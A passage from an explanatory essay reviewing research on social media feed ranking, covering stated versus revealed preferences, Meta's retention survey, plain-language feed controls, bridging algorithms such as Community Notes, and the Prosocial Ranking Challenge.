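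An ordinary reply still counted as much as ten likes. In the example above, replies to strangers would contribute 43% of the points instead of two-thirds, so the incentive would be weaker but would remain. The boost moves friends' posts ahead of strangers' provocations, but it counts an angry reply to a friend the same as a kind one. Bier published no figures that would let anyone check the order-of-magnitude claim. The study's data come from 2024, before X introduced its current ranker, so they can't establish what the feed does now.

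### Follow lists that ranking has already shaped

Both audits treat the accounts people follow as deliberate choices, which is only partly right because people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed. Suppose the For You feed shows someone an angry post by a commentator they have never heard of, and they follow the commentator. The commentator's posts then appear in their chronological feed too, and an audit counts those posts as the user's choice.

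This makes the two feeds look more alike than they would if ranking had never influenced anyone. If people write posts to suit the ranking, that has the same effect, because their posts appear in both feeds. The audits therefore probably underestimate how much engagement ranking has changed what people see, but neither design can measure by how much.

### Giving everyone the same posts

A mock feed avoids the problem, because the researcher chooses the posts. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia used one in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) to study American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among the posts according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal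 feed.

Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they didn't engage with those posts any more than with the low-quality ones. One participant said in the survey that liking a single conspiracy post had led to a large number of similar posts they didn't want.

In follow-up interviews, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for an imagined person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that sorted the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds had less in common with the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds did. But the engagement feed ranked posts by overall popularity, as a "most read" box does, rather than by predicting what one person would engage with, so a personalised feed might have matched the participants' feeds more closely.

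The final sample was 20 people. The researchers wanted to interview people about the gap between what they said and what they did, so they reasonably left out four who showed no gap, but the study therefore can't show how common the gap is. The test for a gap was also easy to meet, since it required only that someone engage with a low-quality post and give that type no more than one coin. Ten coins spread as evenly as possible over eight posts leave six of them with one coin each, so a person with no preferences could qualify. The one-minute limit with a visible timer probably also encouraged snap reactions.

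The interviews are more useful as evidence about political variety. The participants' feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas the stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues simulated showed users fewer posts from the other political side. This may be because Kim and colleagues supplied a deliberately balanced set of posts and asked people to design a feed for someone else, which encourages them to think about fairness. People choosing for themselves may be less even-handed. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to users' values could become echo chambers.

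None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether the posts they asked for did them any good. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) comes a little closer by comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

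### Which kind of feed people say they prefer

Polls measure preferences for whole feeds instead of single posts. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a 2026 poll of Americans, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. The heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds, 44% to 38%.

The poll is equally consistent with several explanations for why heavy users are more likely to prefer algorithmic feeds. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to these feeds and even learn to appreciate them. But the preference may come first, since people who enjoy algorithmic feeds have more reason to spend hours on them. Age could also explain much of the pattern if heavy users are younger. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred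 chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Only a study that followed the same people over time, or assigned them to feeds, could separate these explanations.

The reported preference for chronological feeds also seems at odds with Milli and colleagues' audit, where people rated the posts in their own chronological feeds very slightly lower. Some of those who prefer chronological order may object to the company's control over what they see, which ratings of individual posts wouldn't measure. Others may be picturing a feed full of friends that they wouldn't get. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that brands and publishers drown out creators and friends in such feeds. Mosseri was speaking about Australian plans to let users opt out of algorithmic ranking, and added that people on chronological feeds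 spend much less time on the platform, so Instagram has a clear interest in the argument. His claim is still plausible, because sorting by time gives the most space to whoever posts most.

A company that judges its feed by total time spent gives heavy users more weight than light users. If 20 heavy users spend three hours a day on an app and 80 light users spend 15 minutes, the heavy users are a fifth of the people but account for 60 of the 80 hours. A change that suits them can raise the total even if most users would rather not have it.

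## Ranking by what a person says they want

Ranking by total time spent gives heavy users most of the influence. A platform can give light users more influence by asking people what they want, but it won't get many answers. Someone may scroll past 300 posts in a day without answering a survey about any of them. The platform then has to estimate what that person would have answered, or make it much easier for people to say what they want without being asked.

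### From a few answers to a score for every post

To estimate the missing answers, a platform first asks a random sample of users about a post they have just seen. It then corrects for the fact that some kinds of people answer more often than others. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any post, then add the prediction to the ranking score as another term in the value function.

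Correcting for non-response can change the result a lot. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users whether a video was worth their time. 100 heavy users answer, and 60 of them say yes, while 20 light users answer, and 6 of them say yes. The raw share of yes answers is 66 out of 120, or 55%. But each heavy user who answered represents 10 people, and each light user who answered represents 50, so the corrected share is (60 × 10 + 6 × 50) / 2,000, or 45%.

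The correction works only for differences that the platform records. If the light users who answer are mostly the annoyed ones, giving each of them five times the weight of a heavy user makes the estimate too low.

The prediction model also depends on the data the platform already has, which is mostly about behaviour. It might learn, for example, that people who open a video and leave within three seconds usually say it wasn't worth their time. The survey therefore mainly helps the platform interpret behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argued that platforms need this help and can't get it by collecting more clicks.

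### Meta's question about coming back

*Retentive Relevance*, by eight Meta employees (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), describes all four steps on a large, unnamed social media platform. In December 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed users of its video feed in 18 countries. The question appeared at random, right after a video, whether the person had watched it or skipped it. A survey that appeared only after finished videos would have missed most of the videos people disliked.

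People rated how likely they were "to return to [Platform] to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers collected 63,708 answers and weighted them to match the overall user population on age, region, activity and time on the platform. For comparison, they asked other users whether the video was worth their time (76,263 answers) or how well it matched their interests (58,872 answers).

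They then tested whether each answer helped a model predict if the person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Information the model had | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" answer | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" answer | 78.2% | 73.1% |
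| Plus "likely to return" answer | **83.0%** | **76.0%** |

Five points is a big gain from one answer about one video, but the question asks people to forecast almost the same thing the researchers then measured. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after nearly any video. The model already used 28 days of each person's activity, which should account for much of that habit, though not for a plan to spend the next day offline. To rank videos, a platform needs to know how one person's answers differ between videos, and this test doesn't separate that from differences between people.

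The question also combines a stated preference with the company's retention goal. People who answer it are predicting their behaviour rather than judging whether a video was worth their time. The party guest who can't stop eating chips could truthfully answer "very likely" and still want someone to take the bowl away. In practice the two overlap, with a correlation of 0.63 between answers about returning and answers about whether a video was worth the time. The correlation was higher for topics such as learning and DIY (0.69 on average) than for those such as celebrities and fashion (0.51).

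Bakhshi and colleagues favour their question because it predicts retention and the "worth your time" question doesn't. That is a reasonable test if the aim is retention. But a company that keeps only the survey questions that predict return visits will discard the answers that conflict with its retention goal and could have helped correct it.

For live ranking, the team trained a simple model to predict a positive answer ("likely" or "very likely") as opposed to a negative one, leaving out neutral answers. Its inputs include the system's existing predictions of engagement and signs of negative feedback. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the rule is:

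- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed amount α to the video's score
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the positive predictions above it would be correct, and the lower threshold so that about 60% of the negative predictions below it would be correct. The paper doesn't give α and β, so the example below uses invented values of 0.05 and 0.5.

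| Predicted probability of a positive answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.77 | +0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.36 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | −0.14 |

All boosted videos get the same bonus, while the penalty for demoted videos grows as the predicted answer gets worse. A small penalty just below the threshold seems wise, because about four in ten demotions are mistakes.

The team tested the rule on live traffic for 14 days. These are some of the statistically significant changes, with 95% margins of error.

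| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The heading of the paper's results table gives the changes as percentages, while the caption and text give them as percentage points. Percentages are more plausible, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. If the changes are percentages, 10,000 sessions became 10,003, and 10,000 pieces of reported content became 9,864.

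The gain in sessions is less than half the 0.066% gain that led Instagram to launch one of its ranking terms, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The drop in reports is much clearer. But since the model uses negative feedback as an input, the platform might have got some of that drop by increasing its penalty for predicted reports. The published results don't include a comparison with that simpler change.

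The test also measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether users would have rated the new feed more highly if asked. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-day test can't establish long-term value. There is good reason for caution, since Instagram's ranking term for longer viewing had lost most of its effect on sessions after eight weeks of further tuning.

### Buttons that few people press

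User controls let people state a preference without waiting for a survey. Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed* reported that "Show more" temporarily raised a post's ranking score and "Show less" lowered it. Meta's *User Control* lists other options, such as hiding a post, which also trains the system to show fewer similar posts.

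A press can affect other people's feeds too, because models such as X's learn from it to predict who else would press "not interested".

But Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, conclude from earlier research that people seldom use these controls. The research suggests this is because settings pages are hard to find and easy to forget, and because people who press a button often can't tell whether it did anything. Some of the research they cite found that negative feedback on YouTube had a limited effect.

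The buttons are also ambiguous. Someone who presses "not interested" on a video of a sick dog may be tired of dogs, upset by illness or annoyed with the account that posted it. And a single press can be outweighed by other behaviour. If a person watches 40 dog videos in a week and presses the button once, a system that weighs every record equally will estimate that they like dog videos a lot. Shirali's finding that a signal of disinterest that takes little effort greatly reduces the foresight users need therefore holds only if people give the signal and the system gives it enough weight.

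### Asking in plain language

Language models let people make more specific requests. Embeddings, which people can't read, already group similar posts. In a statement reposted by Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram says a language model can now name a cluster of posts, such as "men's fashion". The company can then show people which topics it thinks they like and let them edit the list.

Instagram calls this feature Your Algorithm. It tested the feature for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). The initial list comes from what people have done in the app, so it summarizes their revealed preferences. Users can correct the list, but those who never open the feature don't benefit from this option.

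Facebook has a version too, and in October 2026 it added a chatbot prompt where people can describe what they want in their own words. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the prompt covers both the main feed and Reels. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". The answer could show whether the problem was the dog or the illness.

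On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta (2026) states that the request changes their feed for three days, and that people can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. A private version lets people choose whether the change lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

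Facebook gives newly added topics extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). This could help the user in the earlier example, whose early clicks led the system to show only cooking. A request for chess would put chess posts in the feed, and the system could again collect evidence about the user's interest in them. After the extra weight ends, though, chess may need clicks to stay there, like any other topic. In that case, the request would have given chess a trial without changing the system's longer-term objective.

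The size of the extra weight matters as much as its duration. Suppose posts need a score of 0.30 to reach the top of someone's feed and chess posts score 0.10. A bonus of 0.05 would change nothing the user could see, while a bonus of 0.25 would move chess posts to the top. The control would look the same in both cases. The best evidence of its effect would be an experiment comparing people's feeds, and their opinions of those feeds, with and without their requests.

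### What people leave out of a request

Researchers have gone further and built feeds that rank posts mainly by users' written requests. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Bluesky in which users describe a feed and a language model proposes sources and rules for what to include. The system collects posts from those sources and uses a language model to score them against the rules. Users decide how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order, and can edit every stage.

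Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in a study lasting several weeks. It helped them find new posts, filter out irrelevant or toxic ones, and feel more in control. But it also took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found tiring. They favoured a mix of intentional and engagement-based feeds. A study of this size can show that such feeds are usable, but not how many users would make the effort to create one.

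Perhaps most people don't need to build their own feed. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users do so on platforms that allow it. Yet Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A few enthusiasts can build feeds for many others, although each feed reflects its maker's wishes and may only roughly fit the other people who use it.

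People who write a request still tend to leave out things that matter to them. One participant in Popowski and colleagues' study asked for sports news without mentioning a preference for American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and got mostly soccer. Another wanted to know what was happening in "my community" but didn't say where that was. Even a specific request can be ambiguous. Ammon News says a Threads user might, for example, ask for "less stressful news," which could mean fewer stressful stories or calmer coverage of the same events.

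Popowski and colleagues tested whether an interview could fill these gaps. They recruited 400 Americans and asked each to write a description of a feed. About half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and what they liked or disliked in a post. The others read brief instructions on the same points and wrote a second description. Using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, the system built one feed from each person's first description and another from their interview or second description. Participants compared the two feeds without knowing which was which.

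| How people made the second description | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | **48%** | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview clearly helped, though it did not help everyone. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. Instructions alone made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to come from being asked specific questions with examples.

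Some people found the interview feed repetitive. Others added so many conditions that few available posts met them. One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the short first description than from the detailed second one. A larger pool of posts would help, as would a warning when a request is too narrow.

The interview may also have changed what people wanted. Those who went through it rated even the posts from their first description lower than the other group did, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they were looking for. If so, a platform can't treat stated preferences as fixed, because the way it asks affects the answer.

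This experiment ranked both feeds by written wishes, so it can't show whether either was better than an engagement-ranked feed. The ranking also left out engagement, recency and each post's author, all of which a real feed would probably use.

### Wishes that change

A good description can soon go out of date. Someone may want football news during a tournament and none afterwards, so it makes sense for Threads to let requests expire. But a short expiry works less well for lasting preferences, because a person who never wants to see diet advice would have to repeat the request every week.

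Barua and colleagues' Compass prompts people to update their wishes while they watch. It is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass may suggest a rule to avoid video games. If it can't tell whether a video fits an existing wish, it asks the user. It removes unwanted videos before they appear and sometimes inserts wanted ones.

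Compass also produces fake engagement. When fewer than 6% of the videos in a person's feed over 48 hours match something they want more of, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more like them. This is indirect, but an outside developer has few other ways to influence a recommender that learns from behaviour.

The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over 10 days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight people used the full system, and the other seven used a version without prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to change their wishes or start another round of fake engagement.

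| Average per participant | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a wish | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that matched their wishes | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people without prompts made only one refinement between them, and one forgot the system existed. These were paid volunteers who had just completed an hour of onboarding, so ordinary users would probably neglect a settings page even more.

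At least in this group, people watched what they asked for, contrary to the worry that people ask for worthy things and then ignore them. With prompts, the requested videos made up about half of the feed but almost three-fifths of viewing time. People therefore watched the average requested video for roughly 1.5 times as long as the average other video, although differences in video length could explain some of that gap.

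Much of the difference between the groups came from the full system doing more. It ran an average of 21.5 rounds of fake engagement per person, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and inserted 107 videos in total. Its users reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections, and most were probably more enthusiastic about the idea than a typical viewer.

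### Values instead of topics

Values change more slowly than interests, so a feed that ranks by them might need less upkeep. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built one for X using the 19 values in Schwartz's list. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and users give each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the sum of its ratings multiplied by those weights:

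score(i) = w₁v₁(i) + w₂v₂(i) + … + w₁₉v₁₉(i)

Suppose someone sets caring to 1, reputation to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about volunteering that rates 4 for caring and 0 for reputation scores 4. A celebrity's announcement of a donation that rates 5 for caring and 4 for reputation scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the post about volunteering ranks higher. This weighted sum has the same form as an engagement value function, but the user sets the weights, and the ratings describe the post instead of predicting the viewer's reaction.

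The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 participants saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one that ranked posts by a single value important to them. They picked the right feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In the second, 250 participants set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight, but only 61.5% if they had changed several.

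More detailed control can therefore make its effect harder to notice. A person who balances six values may get a feed that fits them better but be unable to tell it from the one they had before, which gives them little reason to keep adjusting it. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the value-ranked feed, and the second also measured how demanding the sliders were to use. They don't show whether people liked that feed more than X's. All the posts came from X's For You feed, so users could reorder what X had selected but couldn't add anything it had left out.

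### Feeds that only agree with the user

A feed can match someone's wishes closely and still be narrow. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from stated preferences showed people fewer posts by their political opponents. Among participants who could adjust every value with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders, 94% chose weights that correlated positively with their own values. A feed weighted this way will tend to show people posts by others who share their values.

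Ranking by what people say they want doesn't always narrow their feeds. Participants chose to increase values such as caring and equality more than achievement or wealth, so their feeds contained more about other people's welfare. Barua and colleagues also found no significant difference in the variety of videos between their two groups. But they measured overall variety, which could stay the same even if every political video in a feed came from one side, and a study of 15 people would miss all but large differences.

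Better surveys and clearer requests won't solve this problem, because the user may be entirely satisfied. Any harm falls partly on others, for example when two groups in the same town each see only their own side's posts about the other. In the first section's example, only post S was likely to have all three users' approval, and a platform can't find such posts by asking user 1 alone.

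## Ranking by approval across groups that disagree

Bridging-based ranking identifies posts like S from the responses of people on different sides of a divide. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines its goal as greater mutual understanding and trust between such people. No platform can measure that for every post, so most versions rank by approval from both sides, known as *diverse approval*. People can approve of a post without agreeing with it, for instance because it treats their side fairly. Ranking by diverse approval also differs from simply showing people more posts from the other side, which some research suggests can worsen relations.

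The first section's example ranked posts by their lowest approval from any one user. With many users, a platform can use the lowest approval from any group instead:

score(i) = the smallest value, over all groups g, of the share of g that approves of i

A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used this rule, known as max-min agreement, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025).

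Suppose a platform has 700 users who support party A and 300 who support party B, and everyone who approves of a post clicks "like" on it.

| Post | Approval in A | Approval in B | Total likes | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on party B | 90% | 5% | **645** | 5% |
| Plan to repair a local bridge | 60% | 55% | 585 | 55% |
| Puppy video | 62% | 62% | 620 | **62%** |

The attack gets the most likes because party A has more supporters. If the sizes of the two groups were reversed, it would get only 305 likes, but its lowest approval would still be 5%.

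Bridging ranks the puppy video first, which is a weakness of the method. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that promoting puppy videos could raise approval across groups that disagree without improving political discussion. A platform can avoid this by comparing political posts only with other political posts.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known use of bridging is X's Community Notes, originally named Birdwatch, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the public only those that score high enough. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group could get any note shown by rating it helpful.

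In February 2022, Twitter replaced this vote with a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of the midpoint and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and shared viewpoint explain. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if i_n was at least 0.40.

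The system fits all these terms to the ratings people gave, much as a recommender learns users' tastes, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. Community Notes estimates the product f_u × f_n in order to discount it, whereas a recommender would use it to show people notes that suit them.

For example, suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater sits at either +1 or −1 on the line. Two notes each have 95 helpful ratings out of 100. For the first note, all 95 helpful ratings come from raters at +1, and the five unhelpful ratings come from raters at −1. The values i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because they predict 1 for raters at +1 and 0 for raters at −1. For the second note, 48 of 50 raters at +1 and 47 of 50 at −1 found it helpful, which gives i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.01. The old vote would have published both notes, but the formula publishes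 only the second.

If only raters at +1 had rated the first note, the ratings alone couldn't show whether it was helpful or merely partisan. The fitting procedure therefore penalises large values, and it penalises i_n five times as heavily as f_n. In this example, i_n would be about 0.08 and f_n about 0.42, so the note would stay hidden until people on the other side rated it.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the old vote, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the new selection about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points. The company used this survey to choose between several formulas, which tends to overstate the chosen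 formula's effect. In the next survey, the reduction was 26%, though that survey included notes that scored too low for publication.

### Who defines the groups

A bridging score depends on which disagreements the system measures, and Community Notes measures only one. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the basic Community Notes formula to 212.9 million ratings. Adding a second viewpoint number for each rater and note reduced prediction errors by 6%, while adding a third hardly helped. The first number mostly reflects left-right politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies.

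Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 71.5% of those that also divided raters least on the second measure, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may be worse. Adding the second number to the formula wouldn't get the unpublished notes published, because their i_n would stay low. X would have to decide whether to require support across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is more lenient.

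The choice of groups also determines whom the ranking protects. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Suppose 5% of each party's supporters belong to that minority, and 70% approve of a post mocking it. The post gets a high score of 70%. If the platform counts the minority as a third group, the score falls to nearly zero because almost none of its members approve.

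But under the max-min rule, every group the platform recognises gets a veto. If people who believe the Earth is flat counted as a group, accurate posts about space would score badly. No formula can determine which groups deserve that power. Even if the platform infers the groups from data, someone still has to choose how many divides the model can represent. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest restricting the kinds of agreement that count, and ideally letting the people affected decide how far to use bridging, for example through citizens' assemblies.

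### Whether agreement is a mark of truth

Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies because partisan bias can't easily explain it. But opponents can make the same mistakes, so a myth that both Democrats and Republicans believe can get a high bridging score.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the quality of notes before and after Community Notes changed its formula. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but with so few notes the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.155). Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The new formula also gave fewer notes a verdict than the old vote would have. Because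 this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes on the platform may explain some of the results.

A correct note can also fail because one side dislikes what it says. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, warns that bridging may neglect verifiable but contentious claims. Andreou and Sirivianos's data fit that concern. X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. The rates alone don't show how many accurate notes X withheld, since contentious subjects may also attract more bad notes.

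Community Notes has put further pressure on dissenters by judging raters partly on whether they agree with the outcome. The 2022 system ignored raters who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for authors together removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, the company also began requiring new contributors to build a record of matching the final verdicts before they could write notes.

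*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in the smaller camp then moved closer to the majority. Their average distance from the midpoint fell from 0.52 to 0.41, and controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which may also have changed who took part and how they rated. Still, the incentive to conform is clear, and it undermines the case for bridging, because agreement between the two sides is no longer independent evidence if raters on one side are guessing what the other will say.

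Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings are consistent after the formula accounts for their viewpoint and leniency. Someone who reliably disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. In their tests, this method also predicted unseen ratings better than X's.

A strict rule is reasonable for notes because a bad note appears directly under someone's post, where everyone who views the post can see it. Wojcik and colleagues therefore chose to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones. A feed can be less strict. If bridging is one term in the value function, a correct but unpopular post loses some points but can still reach people who want it. A separate score for reliability can also lower the rank of popular myths. Bridging is therefore easier to defend as one part of a ranking objective than as the whole objective.

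### Moving hostile posts on X

Experiments on feeds have mostly used software to judge posts instead of collecting approval from opposing groups. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. Their study involved 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it in 2025.

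Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down in one group's feeds and added them to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group.

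Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer flagged posts raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because the two changes moved ratings in opposite directions. The effects were about the same size, which is slightly odd because one change cut exposure by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%.

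People who saw fewer flagged posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but these effects had faded by the final survey. Their likes, reposts, visits and time on X did not change significantly. The treatment lasted only a week, so the experiment can't show whether the warmer feelings would have lasted or grown.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer experiment. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which had won a competition for researchers. A browser extension changed each person's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment lasted six months around the 2024 presidential election, though three of the rankers started about a month late.

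The five rankers worked quite differently:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
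- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings.

The table gives the effects compared with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

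| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **+0.32** |

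The main result is that polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations in the pooled analysis. The measure combines warmth towards each party with comfort at having friends in it. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other averaged about 40 degrees. It narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but this change was not significant at the 5% level by itself. About half of the overall change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

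Pooled across the rankers, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The extension measured only desktop use, which averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, so these changes amount to roughly 7%, 11% and 11%.

The pooled times seem to reflect two of the rankers rather than all five. They are almost identical to the results for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, whereas a simple average of the five effects on X is only +0.13 minutes. This may be because the other three rankers started late and the pooled calculation compares users at the same stage of treatment on the same date.

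Reports of negative experiences rose. The user experience index is based on whether people said they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of its decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Trust in other people rose slightly, but there was no detectable change in well-being, news knowledge (even with Add News), empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

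Only two rankers significantly reduced polarization individually, and the experiment was too small to show which of the five worked best. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they aren't fully independent because they share a control group. Stray and colleagues also registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes it more likely that one will pass the 5% threshold by chance.

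Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the definition of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and reduced the time people spent on X. It was a weak test of bridging, though, because it relied on a language model's predictions of what each party's supporters would value, which the team had not systematically checked. Add News, which had the largest estimated effect, selected posts by the outlet's reliability and the user's interests and did not measure approval across parties. The Challenge therefore provides better evidence for the claim that changing a feed can slightly reduce hostility than for the claim that ranking by cross-party approval does so.

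### Whether effects this small matter

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for any one person. If polarization follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated groups would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarized also share less polarizing material. And creators might write differently if the ranking rewarded them for it. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure any of them.

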